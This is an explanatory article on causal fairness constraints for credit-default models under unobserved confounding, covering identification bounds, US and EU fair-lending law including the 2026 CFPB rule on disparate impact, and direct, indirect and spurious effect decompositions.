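# Fairness constraints that remain robust to unobserved confounding in credit-default and lending models

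## Credit default models and the problem of missing variables

A credit default model uses a lender's records on a loan applicant to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use that probability to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Anti-discrimination law limits how much the estimate may depend on protected attributes such as race, sex or national origin. Machine learning researchers have tried to build similar limits into the models as fairness constraints, which a model must satisfy during training.

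A fairness constraint can use only recorded data. If an unrecorded variable, which statisticians call an unobserved confounder, influences both an applicant's group membership and the data in their file, a model may pass its fairness test and still be unfair, because the test relies on a wrong estimate of what causes what. A constraint is robust to unobserved confounding if unfairness would stay within a stated tolerance for any confounder whose influence is below some limit.

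### From an application to a loan

A credit default model is trained on a table of past loans. Each row lists one borrower's features (income, debts, years of credit history) and whether that borrower defaulted, which often means falling 90 days or more behind on payments within two years. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predicted probabilities fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, f, the predicted probability of default.

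For decades the usual model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Some lenders now use far larger models. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, which offers instalment loans at shop checkouts, has started using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, whereas a conventional credit score captures only summaries. Lenders also have more kinds of data to use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, lists rent and utility payments among the data that lenders can analyse for people with no credit score.

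Lenders must turn a predicted probability of default into a decision. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) describes the simplest rule, which is to accept every applicant whose score falls on the safe side of a cutoff and reject the rest. Many lenders also charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates. Experian's *What Is Risk-Based Pricing?* reports that average rates on new-car loans in the first quarter of 2026 ranged from 4.55% for the top band of credit scores to 16.01% for the bottom band. Applicants below a lender's minimum score may get no offer.

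In an older report to Congress, the Federal Reserve made a good argument for risk pricing. Once lenders could charge for risk, they began lending to people who had previously gone without credit or borrowed outside the mainstream market. But risk pricing also means that a distorted score can cost applicants money even when their loans are approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites work by Fuster and colleagues, who put machine-learning credit models into a simulated mortgage market. Credit expanded overall, but the gap in interest rates between racial groups could widen.

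### Training under a constraint

Deleting the column for a protected attribute often fails to keep that attribute out of a score, because other columns carry much of the same information. A recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one is a proxy. Surname and address, for instance, are proxies for race. GAO relays a researcher's testimony that some models could infer an applicant's race or gender from the rest of the application.

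*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer can observe a car's colour but not the driver's aggression. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that leaves race out of its model and sets prices by car colour will overcharge them. In the simplest (linear) version of the example, including race in the model removes the unfairness.

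*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a similar result for 20,000 real applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that used no sensitive attributes as inputs still disadvantaged a marginalised subgroup, with a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67. This ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the other's, so 1 means parity. A neural network predicted default more accurately but had a lower ratio of 0.58.

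Kozodoi and colleagues explain that developers can alter the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the scores afterwards. Constrained training takes the second approach. Like ordinary training, it looks for the model with the lowest prediction error, but only among models whose measured unfairness stays within a tolerance, τ, chosen in advance. In practice, the software usually minimises the sum of the error and a penalty that grows when the model exceeds the tolerance.

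Methods of this kind can improve fairness with a modest loss in performance. On seven credit datasets, Kozodoi and colleagues found that they struck a good balance between profit and fairness. To use them, a lender needs full access to the training process and may need a regulator to approve the changed model. Alcarva tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts the applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. The disparate-impact ratio rose to 0.84. The probability that the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.765, compared with 0.792 for the unconstrained neural network.

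A lender that constrains the ratio of approval rates may be constraining the wrong quantity, because the ratio does not show why the rates differ. Immigrants might score worse because the model counts immigration against them, because employers pay them less, or because they happen to work in riskier trades, and a court or regulator might view each reason differently. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show that statistical measures cannot separate these mechanisms without assumptions about what causes what, however much data the analyst has.

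### One bank's causal graph

Those assumptions can be written down as a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another. As Plečko and Bareinboim explain, drawing an arrow assumes little, since the influence may turn out to be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence. A two-headed arrow between two variables represents an unrecorded shared cause.

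Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example from lending. A bank predicts default from an applicant's occupation and wage, the size of the loan, the presence of a guarantor, the applicant's housing situation and the applicant's credit history. Whether the applicant is an immigrant worker should not affect the result. Race is missing from the data, yet it may affect both who is an immigrant worker and what a credit history looks like. The variables can be sorted like this:

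- A, the protected attribute, is being an immigrant worker.
- M, the mediators, are features that A affects and that in turn affect the score. Wage, housing, guarantor, loan size and credit history all plausibly qualify. A newcomer may know nobody in the country who could guarantee a loan.
- Z, the observed confounder, is a recorded background variable associated with both A and default, which A did not bring about. Occupation can serve, if it means the trade a person learned before any move.
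- U, the unobserved confounder, is race, with one arrow to A and another to credit history.
- f, the score, receives an arrow from every column the bank feeds into the model.

Occupation can affect both immigration and default, because work visas often depend on a person's trade and some trades pay more steadily than others. In that case, it is a confounder. But if being an immigrant pushed a trained nurse into cleaning work, the job on the application form is a mediator. The bank's data look the same either way, so someone who knows the labour market has to decide which role occupation plays.

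The graph also treats the score f and the actual default as separate nodes. Many unrecorded factors, such as illness or financial help from a relative, can affect whether a borrower defaults. None has an arrow directly into f, because the bank computes f only from its recorded columns. Race can affect the score only through those columns, which include credit history and, because race also affects who is an immigrant worker, any columns that immigrant status influences.

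A difference in average scores between immigrant workers and nationals can therefore have several sources, and causal definitions of fairness limit each one separately. Schröder and colleagues warn that a bank that gets the sources wrong may refuse immigrant workers who would have repaid and lend to nationals who will not, which also hurts the bank's profits.

### Why the data yield a range

Suppose that among applicants in a single trade, 40% of immigrant workers have a thin credit history, compared with 20% of nationals (the figures are invented). How much of that 20-point gap is caused by being an immigrant worker?

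Immigrant status may explain the whole gap between the 40% of immigrant workers and the 20% of nationals who have thin credit histories. Credit records seldom follow people across borders, so newcomers start with no history, and race may play no part. But the same gap could arise if immigrant status had no effect. Suppose lenders have turned away one racial group for years, so that 52% of its members have thin histories, compared with 12% of everyone else, regardless of where they were born. If that group makes up 70% of immigrant workers and 20% of nationals, the averages are again 40% and 20%.

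Because the bank didn't record race, its table would be the same in both worlds. A million more rows would make the 40 and the 20 more precise but wouldn't show which world is the real one. Statisticians call an effect identified when every causal account that fits the graph and the data gives the same answer. Here the effect is not identified, because at least two accounts fit and give different answers. If the bank had known each applicant's race, it could have distinguished the two worlds by comparing immigrants with nationals of the same race.

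Most work on causal fairness avoids this problem by assuming that no such variable is missing. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) describes "no unmeasured confounding" as the most common of the field's untestable assumptions. Under this assumption, the bank in the example would attribute the full 20 points to immigrant status in both worlds.

Still, the second world requires two large differences, one of 50 points in racial make-up between immigrants and nationals and one of 40 points in thin histories between racial groups. Suppose the bank learns from a census that the make-up differs by at most 25 points, and has reason to treat the 40 points as a ceiling. Race can then account for at most 10 of the 20 points, so immigrant status must account for at least 10. If race instead masked part of the effect of immigrant status, that effect could be as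 high as 30 points. The bank therefore knows only that the effect lies between 10 and 30 points, which is enough to rule out zero.

A sensitivity model caps how strongly a confounder may act without specifying what the confounder is. Schröder and colleagues use such a cap in training and require the worst value in the resulting range to stay within the tolerance. The range can be wide and is no more trustworthy than the cap, but it can still be informative. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), for example, analyzes 1,000 applicants in a German credit dataset, with the analysis set up so that sex directly affects the outcome. Its lower bound on causal harm never fell below 0.172 at any strength of confounding tried.

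### Three gaps in lending data

An unrecorded common cause is only one kind of gap in a lender's records. The bank in the example knows who is an immigrant worker, so it can compute the raw difference in scores between the groups, but it cannot tell how much of that difference immigrant status causes. Race is one candidate for the missing variable, and there are others. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) draws a graph for mortgage decisions in which race is the recorded protected attribute and the unrecorded causes include inherited wealth, school quality and neighbourhood disinvestment. These causes connect mediators such as the debt-to-income ratio with the lender's decision, whereas race in the immigrant-worker example connects the protected attribute with a mediator. A method built for one of these arrangements may not work for the other.

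A lender may instead lack data on the protected attribute. Suppose the same bank wants to know whether its scores disadvantage Black applicants. Race is now A, and without data on it the bank cannot compute even the raw difference in scores between groups. The bank can guess each applicant's race from proxies such as surname and address, but it must then account for errors in those guesses. Race can therefore be either the unobserved confounder or the unrecorded protected attribute, depending on which group's treatment the bank is examining.

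The remaining missing variable is repayment, which lenders see only on loans they made. They therefore commonly fit models to accepted applicants and then apply them to everyone who applies, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Kozodoi and colleagues cite an argument by Liu and others that it leads scorecards to overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. Recording every applicant's race would not solve this problem, because the lender would still not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Hidden common causes can make it worse. If loan officers approved people partly on impressions they never wrote down, accepted and rejected applicants with identical files may differ in how likely they are to repay.

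One lender can easily have all of these gaps at once. Race is often missing because, as Schröder and colleagues note, laws in various countries forbid collecting or storing it.

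## What fair lending law forbids and what data it lets lenders hold

Regulation B, the US federal regulation on credit discrimination, forbids lenders to discriminate by race. It also forbids most lenders, usually including card issuers, to ask applicants their race. A lender that wants to check its default model for unfairness must work out what counts as discrimination, which became harder in 2026, and what data it may use to detect it.

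### Two statutes and two kinds of discrimination

Two federal statutes set the main limits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to every kind of credit. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added other grounds, including race, colour, religion, national origin and age. The Fair Housing Act applies to home loans and also protects disabled people and families with children. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under ECOA, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011.

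Lenders commit disparate treatment when they treat an applicant differently because of a protected attribute. Examples include a loan officer who asks Black applicants for a larger deposit and a bank whose default model has a column for race, even if the bank added the column to improve accuracy. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the latest amendment to the regulation, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as a variable, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant, but prohibits it from using any other protected attribute as a variable. American lenders therefore cannot use the remedy from Kusner and colleagues' car-insurance example, where adding race to the model removed the unfairness.

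Using a proxy can also amount to disparate treatment. A bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood to keep out a racial group is discriminating by race. The amended regulation covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected attribute. A lender that chose a feature to help a group could therefore also break the rule.

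Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The doctrine comes from an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs. The requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate and did not predict who would do the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

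### How a disparate-impact claim works

Until July 2026, Regulation B applied the same idea to credit under the name "effects test". Courts divide the burden of proof into three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a policy and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would meet the need as well, with less harm to the group.

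A gap in approval rates alone does not satisfy the first step. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Fair Housing Act case, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who rely on a statistical disparity must tie it to a particular policy. With a default model, the policy might be the whole model, a single feature or the cutoff. Whether the policy caused the disparity is a causal question, but a narrower one than causal definitions of fairness address. Those definitions ask whether group membership itself lowered anyone's score.

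At the second step, lenders nearly always appeal to creditworthiness. The old commentary on Regulation B gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The minimum might exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep it by showing that income is related to creditworthiness at that level of credit.

For a default model, the natural evidence is that the scores predict default in the lender's own data. The CFPB expects lenders whose scoring systems use age to recheck this regularly, for instance by comparing delinquency rates across score bands. This standard is lenient, because a lender can defend a feature at this step even if its predictive power comes partly from earlier discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the CFPB, warns that data modellers can "bake in" prior discrimination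 in this way.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Machine learning has changed the third step the most. A plaintiff challenging a minimum income policy had to think of a better rule, but an analyst can train hundreds of versions of a default model and compare them. The analyst can seldom identify one best model from the data, because versions with different features or settings may predict about equally well while approving different people.

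A typical search starts with the model the lender wants to use. The analyst drops or regroups features, varies the training settings or adds a fairness penalty, then records each version's accuracy and its approval rates by group. The lender adopts the version with the smallest disparity among those that predict nearly as well as the original. SolasAI, one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, sells software that helps lenders find and reduce discrimination in their credit models.

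Neither ECOA nor Regulation B has ever set a figure for how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow the gap between groups. In Alcarva's experiment, debiasing narrowed that gap but made the model slightly less accurate. A plaintiff could call the debiased model a less discriminatory alternative. The lender could reply that it doesn't meet the business need as well because it would approve more people who default.

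Some alternatives are simpler than a new model. Commenters told the CFPB that concerns about disparate impact had led lenders to change how they treat non-taxable income and applicants with criminal records. Both kinds of alternative are usually judged by the gap between groups in approvals or prices, so a search for alternatives can narrow that gap without reducing the causal effect of group membership.

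### The CFPB's case against the effects test

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. A year earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

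The CFPB relies mainly on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court gave great weight to a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The phrase concerns the result of an action, whatever the motive. Employment law has similar wording about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA has no comparable phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the protected attributes.

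The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it adopted the effects test in 1977. In its report, the Senate committee told courts they were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB does not dispute this, but considers it insufficient without supporting language in the act itself.

Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote ECOA. The CFPB points out that the Court also used "because of" in that opinion, with no apparent difference in meaning. "On the basis of" seems too common a phrase to prove much for either side.

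The opponents have a better argument from another part of the Fair Housing Act. Section 805(a) forbids discrimination in home loans in words much like ECOA's, with no mention of effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could lead to liability. ECOA's exemptions are different; the one for age in scoring systems, for example, excuses what would otherwise be disparate treatment.

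This difference is real, but the argument relies heavily on it. The CFPB acknowledges that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first enacted section 805, and that the Court gave only a limited explanation for its reading of section 805(a).

The two sides also disagree about what Congress and the courts have done since 1976. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have restricted ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB regards such inaction as weak evidence of what an older statute means. It says only two federal appeals courts have found disparate-impact liability under ECOA, both with little analysis of the text, and two others have assumed such liability exists without deciding the question.

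On policy, the CFPB argues that fear of liability may push lenders to weigh race when designing policies, deter them from trying new ones, and burden developers of AI models that could expand credit. The opponents have better evidence. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs note that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test. They also cite a comment describing disparate-impact liability as part of a "pro-innovation framework", from a group whose members include the financial technology companies Upstart and Chime. But the CFPB's legal case doesn't depend on these policy concerns, because if its reading of the text is right, it would have to remove the test even if the test worked well.

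### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. They want the court to strike down the whole rule, including the parts that narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule has taken effect while the case proceeds. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027 under Judge Beryl Howell's schedule.

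The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that they must prove that the rule directly interferes with their core business activities. In 2018, a court cited similar grounds when it dismissed an earlier suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance over housing regulations. The consultancies among the plaintiffs, SolasAI and BLDS, have a more tangible complaint because they allege that lenders have already cut back on using their services.

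A second suit followed on 29 October, challenging the same three parts of the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed it in the federal district court in Massachusetts.

Consumer Finance Monitor expects whoever loses the first case to appeal, and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. A victory for the plaintiffs might not settle what ECOA means, because a judge could strike down the rule on other grounds. The plaintiffs also object to the 32-day comment period, the CFPB's analysis of costs and benefits, and the authority of its acting director, Russell Vought.

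The CFPB's reading does not bind the courts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue under ECOA and argue disparate impact. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later invalidates the regulation. A lender would presumably raise that defence for anything it did after July 2026.

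### Where disparate impact still applies

Disparate-impact liability still applies to home loans. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims, so no agency can remove them by changing a regulation. For credit cards, car loans and other credit outside housing, plaintiffs must rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

States can take enforcement action over lenders' default models. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact and that the model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

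The CFPB estimates that its rule applies to roughly 12,000 deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 others, according to HousingWire. One commenter told the agency that banks were unlikely to change their compliance programmes much, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. That seems plausible for a bank that makes mortgages in many states, but a lender that offers only car loans in a state with weak law has much less reason to keep searching for fairer models.

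### Who may ask about race

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But when someone applies for a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home, the lender must ask for their ethnicity, race and sex. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report the answers to the government. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must record its own impression from their appearance or surname.

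In 2010 Congress ordered a similar system for small-business loans, but it has yet to start. The CFPB requires lenders to comply by 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* explains that the agency has also raised the reporting threshold from 100 loans a year to 1,000. It now counts a business as small only if its revenue is at most $1 million, down from $5 million.

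Other lenders may ask about race only for limited purposes, such as a self-test of their own compliance with ECOA. A lender running a self-test must tell applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer, and it may not use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

Many lenders instead estimate race from names and addresses. Some asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that they could keep doing this to check their compliance. The agency declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

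| Type of credit | Asking about race | Disparate-impact liability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home loans | Mandatory for loans to buy or refinance a main home | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Small-business loans | Mandatory for larger lenders from 2028 | Some state laws; ECOA in dispute |
| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Unlawful, apart from self-tests and a few other exceptions | Some state laws; ECOA in dispute |

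### Immigration status

ECOA forbids discrimination based on national origin but not immigration status. Regulation B lets a lender ask about and consider an applicant's immigration status because it may affect the lender's ability to collect the debt. According to the official commentary, a lender may distinguish between a long-time permanent resident and someone in the country temporarily on a student visa.

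A lender may not use immigration status as a pretext for discriminating by national origin. Accepting Canadians on work visas while refusing Mexicans with the same visas and similar finances would be disparate treatment. Some noncitizens have sued lenders under section 1981, an 1860s civil rights law that guarantees equal rights to make contracts, although courts disagree about how far it covers private discrimination against noncitizens. The Massachusetts case against Earnest also concerned a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card.

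If the bank in Schröder and colleagues' example offered car loans in the United States, these rules would let it record who was an immigrant worker, the attribute it wants to protect. They would generally bar it from asking about race, the unobserved confounder, which it needs to estimate the effect of immigrant status.

### Using race to train a model that never sees it

Training a model under a fairness constraint requires data on the group membership of past borrowers, but the finished model does not use group membership to score applicants, so two applicants with identical files receive the same score whatever their race. Lawyers disagree about whether a lender that trains a model this way commits disparate treatment.

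ECOA forbids discrimination against an applicant, and defenders of the practice can argue that no applicant's race affects how the model treats them. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who passed, but it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A lender that adjusts its model before scoring any applicants looks more like an employer designing a test than one discarding the results.

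The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs add that credit is not zero-sum, because a lender that removes an unnecessary barrier can approve more people without turning anyone else away. That is true of a barrier such as a needless document requirement, but it is less convincing for constrained training, which changes how the model ranks applicants. If the cutoff stays the same, some people whom the old model would have approved will now be rejected.

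The CFPB objects that lenders who fear disparate-impact liability will study outcomes by race and change their policies in response. In the agency's view, this can lead them to treat similar people differently to balance the results, which the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids. The clause restricts governments, so it does not directly stop a private lender from choosing a fairness constraint. But ECOA applies to private lenders, and it protects white applicants as well as Black ones.

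This objection has some force because of how a fairness constraint works. Suppose that members of one racial group are more likely to hold an account at a particular credit union, and that having an account there does not predict repayment. Ordinary training would ignore the account, but training with a fairness penalty might lower the predicted risk of account holders to narrow the gap between the groups. The account would then be a proxy for race, and a rejected applicant could argue that the lender designed the model to favour people by race, which the amended Regulation B treats as discrimination.

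The legal risk probably depends on how directly race shapes the model. Testing a finished model seems safest, since Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage self-testing. Using race to choose among several models is riskier, and using it in a training penalty is riskier still. Setting a different cutoff for each racial group would plainly be disparate treatment. For-profit lenders used to be able to consider race openly only through special-purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The 2026 rule bars these lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

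Even a lender that accepts the legal risk may lack usable data. The limits on self-test data seem to rule out using it for training. Mortgage lenders ask applicants their race so that the government can monitor compliance, but it is not clear that lenders may use the answers to build a model. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs cite comments from banking and business groups as evidence that lenders may stop looking for disparities because they fear the CFPB will treat any attempt to fix them as disparate treatment.

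### The European Union's exception

The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Like Regulation B, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit keeps ethnicity out of the model's inputs, because it prohibits lenders from using sensitive data to assess creditworthiness.

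The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. It requires developers of these systems to examine their training data for possible biases. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027.

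EU privacy law normally forbids companies from processing data about racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act makes an exception when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The developer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias.

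Because the exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, a European lender has a stronger argument than an American one for using ethnicity in constrained training. The act does not specifically mention training penalties, so this is open to dispute. Nationality and sex are not sensitive data under EU privacy law, so a bank that wanted to compare immigrant workers with nationals might not need the exception. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity would have to ask them or estimate it from other data before it could use ethnicity in training.

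## Causal definitions of fairness applied to lending

Immigrant workers may get worse scores than nationals because of their status itself, its consequences, or other differences between the groups. To limit the effect of each cause separately, a bank must first measure those effects.

### Three effects that add up to the gap

Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim defined three such effects in 2018. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), Plečko and Bareinboim apply them to a model's predictions by comparing four averages. The table gives invented figures for these averages at the bank. The letter i stands for immigrant worker and n for national. A subscript on f gives the status under which a person receives the score, and the letter after the bar gives the group being averaged. M with the subscript i means the mediators (wage, guarantor, credit history and so on) that a person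 has as an immigrant worker.

| Average predicted risk of default | Notation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant workers as they are | $E[f_i \mid i]$ | 14% |
| Immigrant workers with only the status column changed | $E[f_{n,M_i} \mid i]$ | 13% |
| The same people, had they been nationals all along | $E[f_n \mid i]$ | 10% |
| Nationals as they are | $E[f_n \mid n]$ | 8% |

The direct effect is

$$\text{DE} = E[f_{n,M_i} \mid i] - E[f_i \mid i] = 13 - 14 = -1.$$

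If the immigrant workers were recorded as nationals and their wages, guarantors and credit histories stayed the same, their average predicted risk would fall by one point.

The indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = E[f_{n,M_i} \mid i] - E[f_n \mid i] = 13 - 10 = 3.$$

Here the model treats these people as nationals throughout, and only their files differ. Their average risk is three points higher with the files they have as immigrant workers than with the files they would have had as nationals.

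The spurious effect is

$$\text{SE} = E[f_n \mid i] - E[f_n \mid n] = 10 - 8 = 2.$$

This compares the outcomes immigrant workers would have had as nationals with the outcomes of actual nationals. Immigrant status no longer affects anyone in the comparison, so the remaining two points must come from another difference between the groups, such as their trades.

The observed gap, nationals minus immigrant workers, is 8 − 14 = −6 points, and the effects add up to it:

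$$E[f \mid n] - E[f \mid i] = \text{DE} - \text{IE} - \text{SE} = -1 - 3 - 2 = -6.$$

The minus signs appear because the direct effect measures a change from immigrant worker to national, while the other two effects measure a change from national to immigrant worker. The sum works for any model because each of the two middle averages appears twice and cancels out. Zhang and Bareinboim call it the causal explanation formula, according to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022).

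The calculation above changes the status column before the mediators. Changing the mediators first can give different figures for the direct and indirect effects, for instance if the model penalises a thin credit history more heavily for immigrant workers than for nationals. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest calculating the effects both ways and averaging the results.

The bank can read the 14 and the 8 off its records. It can also compute the 13, because it owns the model and can rerun it with the status column changed. The 10 depends on causal assumptions, because nobody has observed these immigrant workers living as nationals. Without those assumptions, the bank knows only that the indirect and spurious effects total five points. An unrecorded cause of both immigrant status and credit history, such as race, makes the split between them uncertain. In the earlier example of thin credit histories,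 the 20-point gap would be an indirect effect if immigration caused it and a spurious effect if race did.

The direct effect is easy to find here only because the outcome is a computed score. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision or an actual default, so hidden confounding can also distort estimates of the direct effect on those outcomes.

Indirect and spurious effects can cancel, leaving no gap between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires accountants on a test alone. Women do better on the test than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. The indirect and spurious effects are 14 points each, in opposite directions, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. Whether that is fair depends on why women leave, which cannot be determined from hiring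 rates. A lender that trains its model to equalise average scores could make effects cancel in the same way without noticing. Schröder and colleagues therefore set a tolerance for each effect.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues use a different definition, which applies to individuals. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every score s and every file x,

$$P(f_n = s \mid x, i) = P(f_i = s \mid x, i),$$

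and likewise with the groups swapped. For an immigrant worker with file x, the chance of each score must be the same as it would have been had that person been a national.

A nurse moved to the country last year and has no guarantor and eight months of credit history. An analyst with a full causal model first uses her file to estimate background factors that immigration did not affect, such as how carefully she manages money. The analyst then changes her status to national in the causal model, keeps those background factors fixed, and recalculates her wage, guarantor and credit history. The default model scores both versions of her, and it is unfair to her if the scores differ.

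The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. The bank could use the trade she learned before moving and the estimated background factors, but not her raw credit history. This is far stricter than lending law. Kusner and colleagues discuss a borrower whose chance of default changes because a prejudiced employer denies them a job. A model that predicted default perfectly would then be counterfactually unfair, because the protected attribute is a cause of default. The definition allows no business-necessity defence, although Kusner and colleagues accept that some situations call for a version that lets the attribute affect decisions through certain causal paths.

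The definition also allows spurious effects of any size. Kusner and colleagues reply that a cause of the protected attribute should normally count as protected too if it seems objectionable as an input. By that reasoning, the bank should also protect race, which affects who is an immigrant worker but is missing from its records.

Plečko and Bareinboim object that a decision can satisfy counterfactual fairness merely because opposite effects cancel. In their example, women at a company outperform men, which raises their pay, but an executive's bias raises men's pay by the same amount. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so her pay is counterfactually fair, although the company underpays her for her work. The same could happen at the bank if immigrant workers have less existing debt than they would have had as nationals, which lowers their predicted risk by two points, and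 the model adds two points for immigrant status. Each immigrant worker would then get the score they would have had as a national, even though the model adds risk for being an immigrant.

This is a good reason to constrain the direct and indirect effects separately. But an average of either effect can also hide differences between subgroups that cancel out. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company's bias makes young women 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than if they had been men, and favours older women by as much. The average direct effect is zero across all applicants but 3.6 points among the women, because slightly more of them are young. A lender that constrains only group averages could miss a model that disadvantages young immigrant workers and favours older ones, so it should check the effects within subgroups too.

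Counterfactual fairness is also harder to test. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when there are mediators, analysts generally cannot establish whether a model satisfies it, even with a complete causal graph and unlimited data. No one appears in the data both as an immigrant worker and as a national, and causal models that fit the data equally well can imply different outcomes for the same person had their status been different. Kusner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the analyst has the right causal model. Estimating the three average effects requires only a causal graph that omits no confounder.

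### How well the effects match the law

Researchers commonly match the direct effect with disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact. Plečko and Bareinboim have turned this into a procedure in which the analyst supplies the data, a causal graph and a list of variables that business necessity permits. A direct effect counts as evidence of disparate treatment. An indirect effect counts as evidence of disparate impact unless the mediators are on the list, and a spurious effect does unless the confounders are.

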